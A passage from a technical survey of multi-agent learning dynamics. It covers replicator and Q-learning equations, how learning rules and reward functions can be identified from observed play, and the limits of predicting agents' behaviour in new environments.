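In the stag hunt, A becomes more likely to hunt stag whenever B hunts stag more than two times in three, and B responds to A in the same way. Two agents with the same starting policy therefore end up hunting stag if they start above 2/3, and hare if they start below it. The equations also predict the outcome of unequal starts. If $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities that A and B hunt stag, the ratio of $x^2(1-x)$ to $y^2(1-y)$ stays constant along any path, and it equals 1 on the boundary between the two outcomes.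 If A starts by hunting stag 90 per cent of the time, B has to start above about 35 per cent for the pair to end up hunting stag. If B starts at 50 per cent, A at first hunts stag less often, but B rises above 2/3 before A falls below it.

Matching pennies has no point that the agents' strategies converge to. A moves towards heads when B favours heads, and B moves away from heads when A favours heads. The product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ stays constant because A's contribution to its growth, $(1-2x)(2y-1)$, cancels B's, $(1-2y)(1-2x)$. The product is largest when both agents play at even odds. A pair that starts anywhere else follows a closed loop around that point without converging to it.

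Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 from several starting points in each game. They plotted the simulated policies over the predicted directions of movement, and the two agreed closely in all three games. They compared them only by eye, but the predicted paths differ so much in shape that a serious error would have been visible.

The average reward can stay constant while the policy keeps circling. Garrido-Merchán simulated the replicator dynamics for rock-paper-scissors, starting from a policy that chose the three moves with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The product of these probabilities, which should stay constant, was 0.0350 at the start and 0.034995 after 50,000 small time steps. The average reward was zero throughout, so an engineer who watched only the rewards would have concluded that learning had finished, although the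 policy was still changing.

### The equation for softmax Q-learning

Q-learning adds a table of estimates and a temperature, and its equation has to account for both. Tuyls and colleagues derived this equation in 2003. According to *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018), Sato and Crutchfield, working in statistical physics, independently derived the same equation, also in 2003.

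Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, set out the steps. In a game with one state, the value of the next state is the same whatever the agent does, so it has no effect on the choice between actions and can be left out. Kianercy and Galstyan assume that in each short interval the agent tries all its actions, averages the reward of each, and then updates every estimate once. As the interval shrinks, the estimates follow

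$$\dot Q_i = \alpha(E_i-Q_i)$$

Differentiating the softmax formula turns changes in the estimates into changes in the policy:

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\dot Q_i-\sum_k x_k\dot Q_k\Big]$$

Inverting the softmax formula gives $Q_i=\tau\ln x_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Substituting this removes the estimates altogether and leaves an equation for the policy alone:

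$$\dot x_i = \underbrace{\frac{\alpha x_i}{\tau}\Big[E_i-\sum_k x_kE_k\Big]}_{\text{exploitation}} \; - \; \underbrace{\alpha x_i\Big[\ln x_i-\sum_k x_k\ln x_k\Big]}_{\text{exploration}}$$

The exploitation term is the replicator dynamics again, multiplied by $\alpha/\tau$. The exploration term does not depend on the rewards and pulls every policy towards equal probabilities. With two actions it equals $-\alpha x(1-x)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is negative when $x$ is above one half and positive when it is below. If an agent takes an action 90 per cent of the time, that probability rises further only if the action's reward advantage exceeds $\tau\ln 9$, about 2.2 times the temperature. Relative to the exploitation term, the pull grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the agent never abandons an action completely.

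The policies stop changing where the two terms balance. For two agents with the same policy in the stag hunt, this condition is the equation for $x$ given earlier, which gave about 94 per cent stag for a pair of Q-learners. Garrido-Merchán identifies these fixed points as quantal response equilibria, joint policies in which each agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. These equilibria generally differ from Nash equilibria but approach them as the temperature falls to zero.

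Kianercy and Galstyan show that when one agent faces fixed rewards, the equation steadily increases the expected reward plus $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With two learners this no longer holds, because each changes the rewards the other is trying to increase.

### Why ordinary Q-learning departs from its equation

The derivation assumed that the agent updates every estimate in every interval, but ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken. The average change in an estimate is then $\alpha x_i(E_i-Q_i)$ per play, and the extra factor $x_i$ makes the agent slow to learn about actions it rarely takes. Suppose an agent with a step size of 0.01 takes one of two actions 95 per cent of the time for 1,000 plays. It updates its estimate for the other action about 50 times, which leaves about 60 per cent of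 the initial error in that estimate, compared with practically none for the frequent action.

This unevenness can push a policy in the wrong direction. Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 2, but the agent starts with estimates of 10.5 and 10 and a temperature of 1. It takes the better action 62 per cent of the time, so it corrects that estimate more often. On the first play, the better action's estimate falls by $4.7\alpha$ on average and the worse action's by only $3.0\alpha$, which makes the agent less likely to take the better action. If the agent updated both estimates every time, they would fall by $7.5\alpha$ and $8\alpha$, and it would become more likely to take the better action. *Addressing the Policy-bias of Q-learning by Repeating Updates* (2013) notes that such errors can arise early in training or after the environment changes. In multi-agent learning, a partner that is still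 learning continually changes the agent's environment.

Kaisers and Tuyls proposed a remedy in 2010, frequency-adjusted Q-learning. The agent divides its step size by the probability of the action it has taken:

$$Q(i)\leftarrow Q(i)+\frac{\alpha}{x_i}\left[r+\gamma\max_jQ(j)-Q(i)\right]$$

This version of Q-learning updates a rare action's value less often, but each update is proportionally larger. The factor $1/x_i$ cancels the unwanted $x_i$, so the average change is the same as if the agent had updated every action on every play. Garrido-Merchán states that the softmax equation is the exact continuous-time limit of this version but only an approximation for ordinary Q-learning.

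The adjustment can make updates too large when an action's probability is very small. With a step size of 0.01 and an action of probability 0.001, the effective step size is 10, so the agent would move its estimate by ten times the error. The designer has to keep the step size below any probability the agent is likely to reach, or cap the adjustment. According to the 2013 paper, such practical problems limited the policies to which the method applied. The paper's alternative is to repeat updates, which cannot overshoot in this way because each repetition removes only a fraction of the remaining error.

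Before the adjustment existed, Tuyls and Parsons (2007) compared ordinary Q-learning with the equation in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*. They used battle of the sexes, a game in which two agents want to coordinate but prefer different options, and wrote that the simulated dynamics were "precisely those of the direction field". A close match in one game does not rule out the bias, which matters most when initial estimates are far from the true values or when an action has become rare.

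### Why exploration turns the circle into a spiral

Bloembergen and colleagues also simulated frequency-adjusted Q-learners in the three games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a little exploration mainly shifts the end points so that agents no longer choose one action with certainty. At a temperature of 0.3, the equation predicts that a pair in the prisoner's dilemma will go on cooperating about 3 per cent of the time. In matching pennies, exploration changes the whole path, so frequency-adjusted Q-learners spiral into the even mixture of heads and tails instead of circling it as Cross learners do.

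The exploration term causes the difference. The product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$, which stays constant for Cross learners, now changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\left[x(1-x)y(1-y)\right]=\alpha\left[(2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+(2y-1)\ln\frac{y}{1-y}\right]$$

The exploitation terms still cancel, leaving only the contribution from exploration, which is positive unless both agents play at exactly even odds. The product therefore keeps growing, and each circuit brings the pair closer to the centre, where the product is largest.

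Kianercy and Galstyan proved a more general result for two agents with two actions each. They describe each policy by its log odds, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and follow a patch of neighbouring starting points. At zero temperature, the patch may change shape but keeps its area. When both temperatures are positive, the area shrinks steadily. This rules out a permanent loop, because the region inside it would have to keep its area as the agents went round. Every path must therefore end at a fixed point, and matching pennies has only one. This argument works only in two dimensions. With more agents or actions, volumes can shrink while the policies keep cycling or behave chaotically.

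The result contradicted an earlier report of permanent cycles, which Kianercy and Galstyan believe were slow convergence. With the payoffs used here, each circuit close to even odds multiplies the pair's distance from the centre by $e^{-4\pi\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, the pair keeps 88 per cent of its distance after a full turn, so its path in a short simulation would look much like a circle.

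The two agents can use different learning rules, because each has its own equation. Bloembergen and colleagues paired a frequency-adjusted Q-learner with a "lenient" version, which collects several rewards for an action and learns only from the highest. Suppose the lenient agent collects two rewards, and its partner in the stag hunt chooses stag half the time. The better of two attempts at stag is worth $4\times 0.75+1\times 0.25=3.25$ on average, compared with 2.5 for a single attempt and 3 for hare. The lenient agent therefore moves towards stag, which makes stag more rewarding for its partner. The plots by Bloembergen and colleagues show the ordinary learner shifting towards stag as well.

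### Games with several states

When a game has several states, an action affects later rewards by changing the state, and the agents' policies determine how often they visit each state. The first equations for such games described networks of learning automata, which are simple learners that, like Cross learning, store only action probabilities. Each agent keeps one automaton per state and updates it when the game returns to that state, using the average reward since the last visit.

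Bloembergen and colleagues trace how the equations for these networks developed. In 2008 Vrancx and colleagues divided the set of joint policies into regions and gave each region its own fixed replicator equation. The predicted paths turned abruptly at the borders between regions, whereas real learning paths did not. Hennes and colleagues removed the borders in 2009 with the state-coupled replicator dynamics. For agent $i$ and action $j$ in state $s$, the equation is

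$$\dot x^i_j(s)=\chi_s\,x^i_j(s)\left[f^i(s,j)-f^i(s,x^i(s))\right]$$

$\chi_s$ is the share of time that the agents spend in state $s$ under their current policies. $f^i(s,j)$ is the long-run average reward if agent $i$ always takes action $j$ in that state and nothing else changes, and $f^i(s,x^i(s))$ is the same average under the agent's current policy. As before, the bracket compares the action's reward with the average. The factor $\chi_s$ slows learning in states that the agents seldom visit. The equations are coupled because changing a policy in one state alters the time spent in all of them.

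The model assumes that the agents keep returning to every state, so it excludes games with a state that nobody can leave. Bloembergen and colleagues report that Hennes and colleagues found the model described learning automata far more precisely than the earlier one. The model needs one equation for each action of each agent in each state, so a game with two agents, two actions per agent and two states needs eight equations.

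### The deterministic limit of temporal-difference learning

Learning automata keep no value estimates, so these equations do not cover Q-learning in games with several states. Barfuss and colleagues filled the gap for temporal-difference learning, the family of rules that correct value estimates in the way Q-learning does. Their method separates acting from learning. The agents play $K$ steps without changing their policies. Each agent then averages its errors for every combination of state and action, and updates once. As $K$ goes to infinity, the sampled averages become exact expectations and chance disappears. The policy update is

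$$x_{t+1}(s,a)=\frac{x_t(s,a)\,e^{\alpha D(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b x_t(s,b)\,e^{\alpha D(s,b)/\tau}}$$

For Q-learning, the average error is

$$D(s,a)=(1-\gamma)R(s,a)+\gamma M(s,a)-\tau\ln x_t(s,a)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward against the partner's current policy. $M(s,a)$ is the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the states that may come next. The logarithm acts as the exploration term, pulling the policy back towards equal probabilities. With one state, a discount factor of zero and small steps, the update reduces to the softmax equation derived above. With larger steps, the update stays discrete, and the policy can overshoot a fixed point and circle it.

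The limit assumes a great deal about the agents' experience. Each agent averages its errors over the number of times it took an action, so a rare action receives as full an update as a frequent one. Averaging over the batch thus builds in the frequency adjustment that ordinary Q-learning lacks. The limit also replaces the agents' estimates of future reward with the exact values for the current joint policy, as if they had played together forever before each update. Barfuss and colleagues also assume that every agent sees the full state and that the agents keep returning to all states.

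The same method covers two other learning rules. Unlike Q-learning, SARSA uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so its equation replaces the best action in $M$ with an average over the agent's own policy. Actor-critic learning keeps separate estimates of how good each state is and uses them to judge actions. Its equation is SARSA's without the logarithm.

Barfuss and colleagues compared the three rules in a version of matching pennies based on penalty kicks. In one state, agent 1 is the goalkeeper and wins by choosing the same side as the kicker. In the other, the agents swap roles. Only agent 1's choice determines which state comes next. With a step size of 0.02, a temperature of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.1, the equations for Q-learning and SARSA made each agent equally likely to choose either side in both states after about 600 updates. The actor-critic equations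 produced chaotic paths, where tiny differences in the starting policies grow rapidly. As in the one-state game, the policies settled only under the rules whose equations contain the pull towards equal probabilities.

With a step size of 0.8, the actor-critic equations instead settled at a point where agent 1 won every time. Agent 2 would have gained by changing sides, but its probability of doing so had fallen to zero and could not recover, because the update only multiplies a probability by some factor. In exact arithmetic, a positive probability never reaches zero under this update, so computer rounding probably helped to trap the agent there.

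These results are solutions of the equations. Barfuss and colleagues left the comparison with learners that have limited experience to later work, so there are no simulated traces like those for the one-state games. Their two-state prisoner's dilemma shows why the comparison matters. The agents do best by taking turns exploiting each other, which earns each an average of 5 per step, compared with 3 or 4 when both cooperate. The equations never lead to turn-taking if both agents start at exactly even odds, but they do if the agents' starting probabilities differ from even odds by one percentage point in opposite directions and the discount factor is high enough. This is because two identical agents with identical policies receive identical updates, so the equations can never give them different roles. Real learners would soon differ by chance, and even a small difference could be enough to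 start them taking turns.

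## Why does a trained policy not reveal the algorithm that produced it?

The equations of learning predict behaviour from a learning rule and its settings. An auditor who has only the trained agents must instead infer the rule from their behaviour. This works only if a different rule would have led to different behaviour.

Let $\theta$ stand for one complete explanation of an agent: a learning rule, its parameters and its starting point. If somebody ran $\theta$ many times in the same game, the observer's records $D$ would follow some probability distribution $P_\theta(D)$. Two explanations cannot be told apart if

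$$P_\theta(D)=P_{\theta'}(D)\quad\text{for every possible record } D$$

A learning rule is identifiable, among a given set of candidates, if no two explanations with different rules give the same distribution of records. If two do, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, because every record is equally likely under both. The same definition applies to a single parameter. For example, doubling a softmax Q-learner's rewards, initial estimates and temperature leaves all its choice probabilities unchanged. An observer who sees only its actions therefore cannot recover the temperature, but one who also sees the rewards may be able to.

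How far an observer can narrow down the learning algorithm therefore depends on what they record. The final policy is the weakest evidence. The sequence of policies during training includes the final policy, so it rules out at least as many algorithms. Experiments can rule out more still, for example by starting the learner from an unusual policy or pairing it with an unusual partner. The observer then can't distinguish two algorithms only if they behave alike in every experiment the observer can run.

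### Six rules with a common term

Bloembergen and colleagues compare six learning rules for games with two agents and two actions each. Let $x$ be the probability that an agent takes its first action, and let $g$ be the payoff advantage, which is how much more the first action earns on average than the second against the partner's current policy. The equation for each rule contains $g$.

Four of the rules are new here. Infinitesimal gradient ascent moves the policy in the direction that raises the expected reward. "Win or learn fast" does the same, but takes small steps when the agent gets more reward than a reference policy would and large steps otherwise. The weighted policy learner changes the policy more slowly as it nears always choosing the same action. Regret minimisation keeps a weight for each action and cuts it in proportion to how much worse the action did than the best one.

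| Learning rule | Change in $x$ | At $x=0.5$ | At $x=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal gradient ascent | $\alpha g$ | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Win or learn fast | $\alpha_{\min}g$ when winning, $\alpha_{\max}g$ otherwise | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| Weighted policy learner | $\alpha xg$ if $g<0$, $\alpha(1-x)g$ otherwise | 0.0050 | 0.0020 |
| Cross learning | $\alpha x(1-x)g$ | 0.0025 | 0.0016 |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | $\alpha x(1-x)\left[\frac{g}{\tau}-\ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right]$ | 0.0025 | −0.0206 |
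| Regret minimisation | $\frac{\alpha x(1-x)g}{1+\alpha xg}$ if $g<0$, $\frac{\alpha x(1-x)g}{1-\alpha(1-x)g}$ otherwise | 0.00251 | 0.0016 |

The survey lists Cross learning without a step size, but adding one makes the speeds comparable. The numbers come from the stag hunt with every payoff divided by 4, which keeps rewards between 0 and 1. The partner hunts stag with probability 0.8, so stag is worth $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.25=0.85$, hare is worth 0.75, and $g$ is 0.1. The step size is 0.1 and the temperature is 1, except that "Win or learn fast" uses step sizes of 0.1 and 0.2, with the mixed equilibrium as its reference policy.

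At even odds, Cross learning and frequency-adjusted Q-learning change at the same rate because the exploration term is zero. When the probability of stag is 0.8, the Cross learner continues towards stag, but the Q-learner moves back towards even odds because its exploration term, $\ln 4\approx1.39$, is much larger than stag's advantage of 0.1. An observer who can choose the starting point should therefore avoid even odds when trying to tell the two apart. If the partner never changes, the Q-learner settles at 52.5 per cent stag and the Cross learner approaches 100.

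The gap between the Q-learner and the Cross learner depends on the Q-learner's settings. With a step size of 0.001 and a temperature of 0.01, the Q-learner's probability of hunting stag changes at a rate of 0.0025 when the probability is 0.5 and 0.0014 when it is 0.8. The Q-learner eventually hunts stag more than 99.99 per cent of the time. With these settings it looks much more like a Cross learner, so an observer who doesn't know the settings has to compare whole families of explanations.

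Regret minimisation and Cross learning have similar dynamics whatever the current policy. Their speeds differ by 0.5 per cent at even odds and by 0.2 per cent at a probability of 0.8, and the difference vanishes as the step size shrinks. Bloembergen and colleagues left regret minimisation out of a figure for matching pennies because its dynamics were "visually indistinguishable" from Cross learning's. In the stag hunt example, the equations predict that after 100 plays from even odds, the Cross learner will hunt stag with probability 0.7311 and the regret minimiser with probability 0.7318. An auditor who saw only the next action in each run would need more than a million runs to detect that difference reliably.

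Someone who can read the policy after every play can still easily tell the two rules apart from a single update, because the equations describe only average changes. When a learner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, both rules raise its probability of hunting stag by about 0.0025 on average, but the individual updates differ. The Cross learner's probability rises by 0.05 if it hunts stag with its partner, rises by 0.0125 if it hunts stag alone, and falls by 0.0375 if it hunts hare. For a regret minimiser that finds out what both actions would have earned, the probability rises by 0.006 when the partner hunts stag and falls by 0.013 when the partner hunts hare, whichever action it chose itself.

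The resemblance extends to rules that work quite differently. In stochastic fictitious play, an agent forms a belief about its partner from the partner's past actions and usually chooses the best response to that belief. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) shows that the expected motion of this rule and of reinforcement learning with experimentation can both be written as modified forms of the replicator dynamics. In many cases, the two rules therefore reach the same outcome. According to Hopkins, the main identifiable difference is that stochastic fictitious play learns faster. Speed is weak evidence if the observer does not know the step size, because a slower rule can match a faster one by taking larger steps.

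### One rule, several policies

The same learning rule can also produce different policies. The equations predict that two Cross learners in the stag hunt will end up hunting stag or hare depending on where they start. Chance can also lead to different policies from the same start. Suppose both agents begin by hunting stag with probability 2/3, where the average change is zero. With the payoffs and step size above, there is a 4/9 chance that both hunt stag on the first play, which raises both probabilities to 0.70, and a 1/9 chance that both hunt hare, which lowers them to about 0.62. The equations predict that the agents will then move towards stag in the first case and towards hare in the second.

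An auditor who finds one pair hunting stag and another hunting hare therefore cannot conclude that their designers used different algorithms. Grupen's two cooking pairs are a larger example, as both came from the same training set-up. Repeated runs may still help distinguish algorithms, because two algorithms that can each produce both outcomes may produce them at different frequencies, so the definition of identifiability compares distributions rather than single results.

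### Evidence from play

Records of training usually contain actions, not the probabilities behind them. Experimental economists face this problem when they try to work out how people learn in games. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, analyse a model called experience-weighted attraction, in which a player keeps an "attraction" $A_s$ for each action $s$:

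$$A_s(t)=\frac{\phi N(t-1)A_s(t-1)+\left[\delta+(1-\delta)I_s(t)\right]\pi_s(t)}{N(t)},\qquad N(t)=\rho N(t-1)+1$$

Here $\pi_s(t)$ is the reward action $s$ earned or would have earned, and $I_s(t)$ is 1 if the player chose it and 0 otherwise. The parameters $\phi$ and $\rho$ control how quickly old experience fades, and $\delta$ is the weight on rewards from actions the player did not choose. A softmax formula turns the attractions into choice probabilities, with a sensitivity $\lambda$ that corresponds to $1/\tau$.

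The model includes two apparently competing learning rules as special cases. With $\delta=0$, $\rho=0$ and $N(0)=1$, the player learns only from rewards it received, as in reinforcement learning. With $\delta=1$, $\phi=\rho$ and initial attractions that match the player's initial beliefs, it learns by updating beliefs about its opponent. Distinguishing the two rules therefore means estimating the model's parameters.

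Ichimura and Bracht show where identification fails in matching pennies. If $\lambda$ is zero, the player ignores its attractions and chooses heads or tails at even odds, which is also the equilibrium. No other parameter can then be identified, because every record of play is equally probable whether the player has a long memory or none, and whether it attends to missed rewards or ignores them. When $\lambda$ is close to zero but not equal to it, the data can still give good estimates of $\lambda$ and of the product $\lambda\delta$, but not of $\delta$.

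A longer record does not always help either. If old experience fades, so does the effect of the initial attractions, and thousands of later plays then contain almost no information about where the player began. Ichimura and Bracht conclude that estimating the initial conditions requires more players, although a long record can be enough to estimate the memory parameters. For trained agents, the equivalent of more players is more training runs from the same starting point.

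Even when a learning rule is identifiable in principle, a realistic amount of data may not be enough to identify it. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four statistical methods on simulated play, where the true rule was known, and all four had difficulty distinguishing the rules accurately. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, cite this result and add a finding by Wilcox that some conclusions in this literature can depend on treating all players as one representative agent. That is a serious risk with people and with groups of artificial agents that have different learning parameters.

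The true rule may also be missing from the candidates. Salmon (2004), in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, ran an experiment designed to collect more informative data and found evidence that people change their decision rule over time. If they do, a comparison of fixed rules would select the wrong rule that fits best. The same problem arises in a milder form when an engineer lowers an agent's temperature during training.

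### Choosing the opponent

When two learners play each other, each one's behaviour depends on the other's, and they may never reach the situations in which the candidate rules differ. An experimenter can break this dependence by controlling one side. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) fitted a reinforcement model and an experience-weighted attraction model to people's play in two games, each with a single mixed equilibrium. They then simulated the models playing against themselves and had people play against the models.

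In the simulations, the models reproduced the average choices of human pairs, though with less variation. The two opponents' action frequencies were uncorrelated in both the simulations and the human pairs. When a model played against a person who chose an action more or less often than in equilibrium, the model's choices shifted towards the best response. The shift grew almost linearly with the person's deviation, but it was too small to increase the model's earnings significantly. Shachat and Swarthout did not see this pattern in the simulations or in play between people.

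In an earlier study by the same researchers, people played against a computer with a fixed mixed strategy. They began to move towards the best response only when the computer's strategy deviated by more than 15 per cent from its equilibrium value of two thirds, and many then switched to it entirely. A player who adjusts slightly to small deviations and one who ignores them until they are large can have the same average behaviour near equilibrium. Varying the opponent's strategy can distinguish them, much as changing the starting value from 0.5 to 0.8 distinguished the Cross learner from the Q-learner.

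### Many rewards fit one behaviour

So far we have assumed that the rewards are known, but an outside observer may not know them. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers in this field regularly call the reward function "unidentifiable", a problem that arises even with one agent and a fully known policy.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a condition proved by Ng and Russell. Let $R$ list the reward for arriving in each state. An observed policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

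$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge0$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's actions to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Usually many reward functions satisfy it, and a reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy optimal.

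Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change what is optimal in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to a choice of units.

They call the more important kind experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value a square $y$ a little, enough to prefer a shortest path that passes through $y$. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that grid. When the experimenter moves the walls so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most four, the agent goes to $y$, which rules out the explanation that it values only $x$.

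Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can remove this second ambiguity quickly. The experimenter first divides the states into pairs and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each choice reveals the better state, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best one. A similar search finds the worst state. The experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying in one of the other states and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 experiments.

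The proof assumes an optimal agent whose entire policy is visible, and Amin and Singh call such complete control over the environment unrealistic. They simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, the best standard method they tried had an average worst error of more than 5.

An agent that explores reveals more than one that always acts optimally, because its probabilities show how much better one action is than another. But they do not settle the reward either. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the reward remains undetermined up to an arbitrary choice of value function. For an agent that maximises reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy, an observer can assign any number $V(s)$ to each state and set

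$$R(s,a)=\tau\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right]$$

Such an agent would then adopt exactly the observed policy. With a single state, $V$ only adds a constant to every reward, but the inferred rewards still depend on the temperature. If an agent takes one of two actions 73 per cent of the time, that action is worth 1 more than the other if the temperature is 1, and 2 more if the temperature is 2. An auditor who misjudges the temperature, which sets how much the agent explores, will therefore infer the wrong difference in reward.

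Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the ambiguity of a data source and the tolerance of an application in the same way, by the changes to the reward that leave the data or the application's result unchanged. Any reward that makes the same actions optimal is enough to reproduce an optimal policy in the same environment, but using the reward elsewhere requires more information.

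For example, a softmax agent might choose between a reward now and a reward one step later, which it weights by half. If the rewards are 3 now and 4 later, the immediate option has an advantage of $3-2=1$. If they are 1 now and 0 later, the advantage is also 1, so the agent behaves identically. But an agent that weights the later reward by 0.9 does better by waiting in the first case and worse in the second. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves this more generally for cases where the observed agent discounts the future differently from the agent that will use the reward. Any reward then has a counterpart that produces the same observed policy but a different optimal policy for the agent that will use it.

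*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount rates can also be enough to identify that reward up to a constant, in a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards.

One reward may also lead to several policies, as one learning rule may. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an optimal agent may have several equally good policies. An observer can assume that the agent chooses among the best actions with equal probability, but a real agent may have settled on one of them by accident.

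In games, each agent has its own set of possible rewards, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that even infinite data generally cannot narrow such a set to a single reward. That paper lets one player change its own policy to create new environments for the other. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) gives an outsider more power, with an algorithm that adds payments and signals to an unknown game and learns the agents' rewards. The algorithm does not assume that the agents play an equilibrium, but it does assume that they are no-regret learners, whose average reward eventually matches that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

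### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer might try to predict what the agent will do next without recovering the rule or the reward. Past behaviour may be a good guide in familiar situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what happens when the environment changes. They generously assume that the observer sees the rewards, that the agent maximises them according to some internal model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the original environment. They call an agent with such an accurate model "grounded".

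Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. A patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and there are five equally common types of patient. The table lists whether each type recovers under treatments 0 and 1. The last two columns give the predictions of two internal models for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers without the drug (treatment 0, 1) | With the drug, first model (0, 1) | With the drug, second model (0, 1) |
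|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Without the drug, both models make the same predictions, and a system using either one prefers treatment 1. With the drug, a system using the first model still prefers treatment 1, but one using the second prefers treatment 0. The models' predictions match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They can differ for the other types because nobody has seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1.

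This also explains how Bellot and colleagues calculate their limits. Among all patients, 40 per cent have a blood pressure of 1 and recover under treatment 1, while 20 per cent have that blood pressure and recover under treatment 0. In the worst case for treatment 1, the other 60 per cent all recover under treatment 0 and none recover under treatment 1, so treatment 1's advantage is $0.4-(0.2+0.6)=-0.4$. In the best case, the reverse is true and its advantage is 0.8. Since the range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

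If more than two thirds of patients had a blood pressure of 1 and their recovery rates stayed the same, treatment 1 would certainly be the better choice. For changes that fix some variables at known values, Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition under which the observer can rule out at least one decision, which they call weak predictability. If the condition fails, there are always two internal models that fit all the behaviour but disagree about which decision is best. Strong predictability means that only one decision remains. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities.

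If the observer and the agent know that some variables will behave differently but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. Some information about the new environment helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose the system moves to a population in which 90 per cent of patients have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40 per cent, for unspecified reasons. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage is then −0.55, so treatment 0 remains possible.

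Bellot and colleagues analyse a single agent, but replacing an agent's partner also changes the effects of the agent's actions, as it does for the agent that waits beside the stag.

The limits that Bellot and colleagues derive allow for every internal model that fits the data, including models that training would rarely produce. An observer with good reasons to exclude some of these models can predict more. Errors in the agent's model make prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues let the agent's beliefs differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage fell from −0.4 to −0.55. It fell to −0.64 when the agent pursued its own idea of health, which agreed with the recorded measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases where that measure indicated recovery. With no known relation between what the agent pursued and what the observer measured, the limit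 fell to −1, the lowest possible value.

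## Can the learning rule be recovered by watching agents play?

An observer who watches agents learn must know or assume either their rewards or their learning rule to infer the other. If the rewards are known, the observer can fit an equation for how the policies change, and if a learning rule is assumed, the observer can infer something about the rewards from successive policies.

### Fitting an equation to five observations

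Side-Information Assisted Regression (SIAR) uses known payoffs to estimate the equation that describes how agents learn. Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023), in *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, designed it for cases where the observer sees only a short stretch of a single learning path. They assume the observer can find out the payoffs separately, for example by questioning the agents once or, on a road network, by estimating travel times from traffic data.

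The observer records the agents' policies $x(t_k)$ at a few moments and estimates how fast each policy is changing. SIAR then looks for one set of polynomials $p_i$ per agent that comes as close as possible to the observed speeds:

$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|p_i(x(t_k))-\dot x_i(t_k)\right\|^2$$

With so few observations, many polynomials fit equally well. SIAR narrows the choice with constraints, which Sakos and colleagues call side information. The observer decides which constraints to impose.

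| Constraint | What it requires | Learners that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward invariance | Probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | None |
| Positive correlation | No agent moves in a direction that lowers its own reward against the others' current policies | Q-learners that explore |
| Nash stationarity | Agents that start at a Nash equilibrium stay there | Q-learners that explore |
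| Anonymity | Agents in interchangeable positions follow the same equation | Agents with different step sizes |
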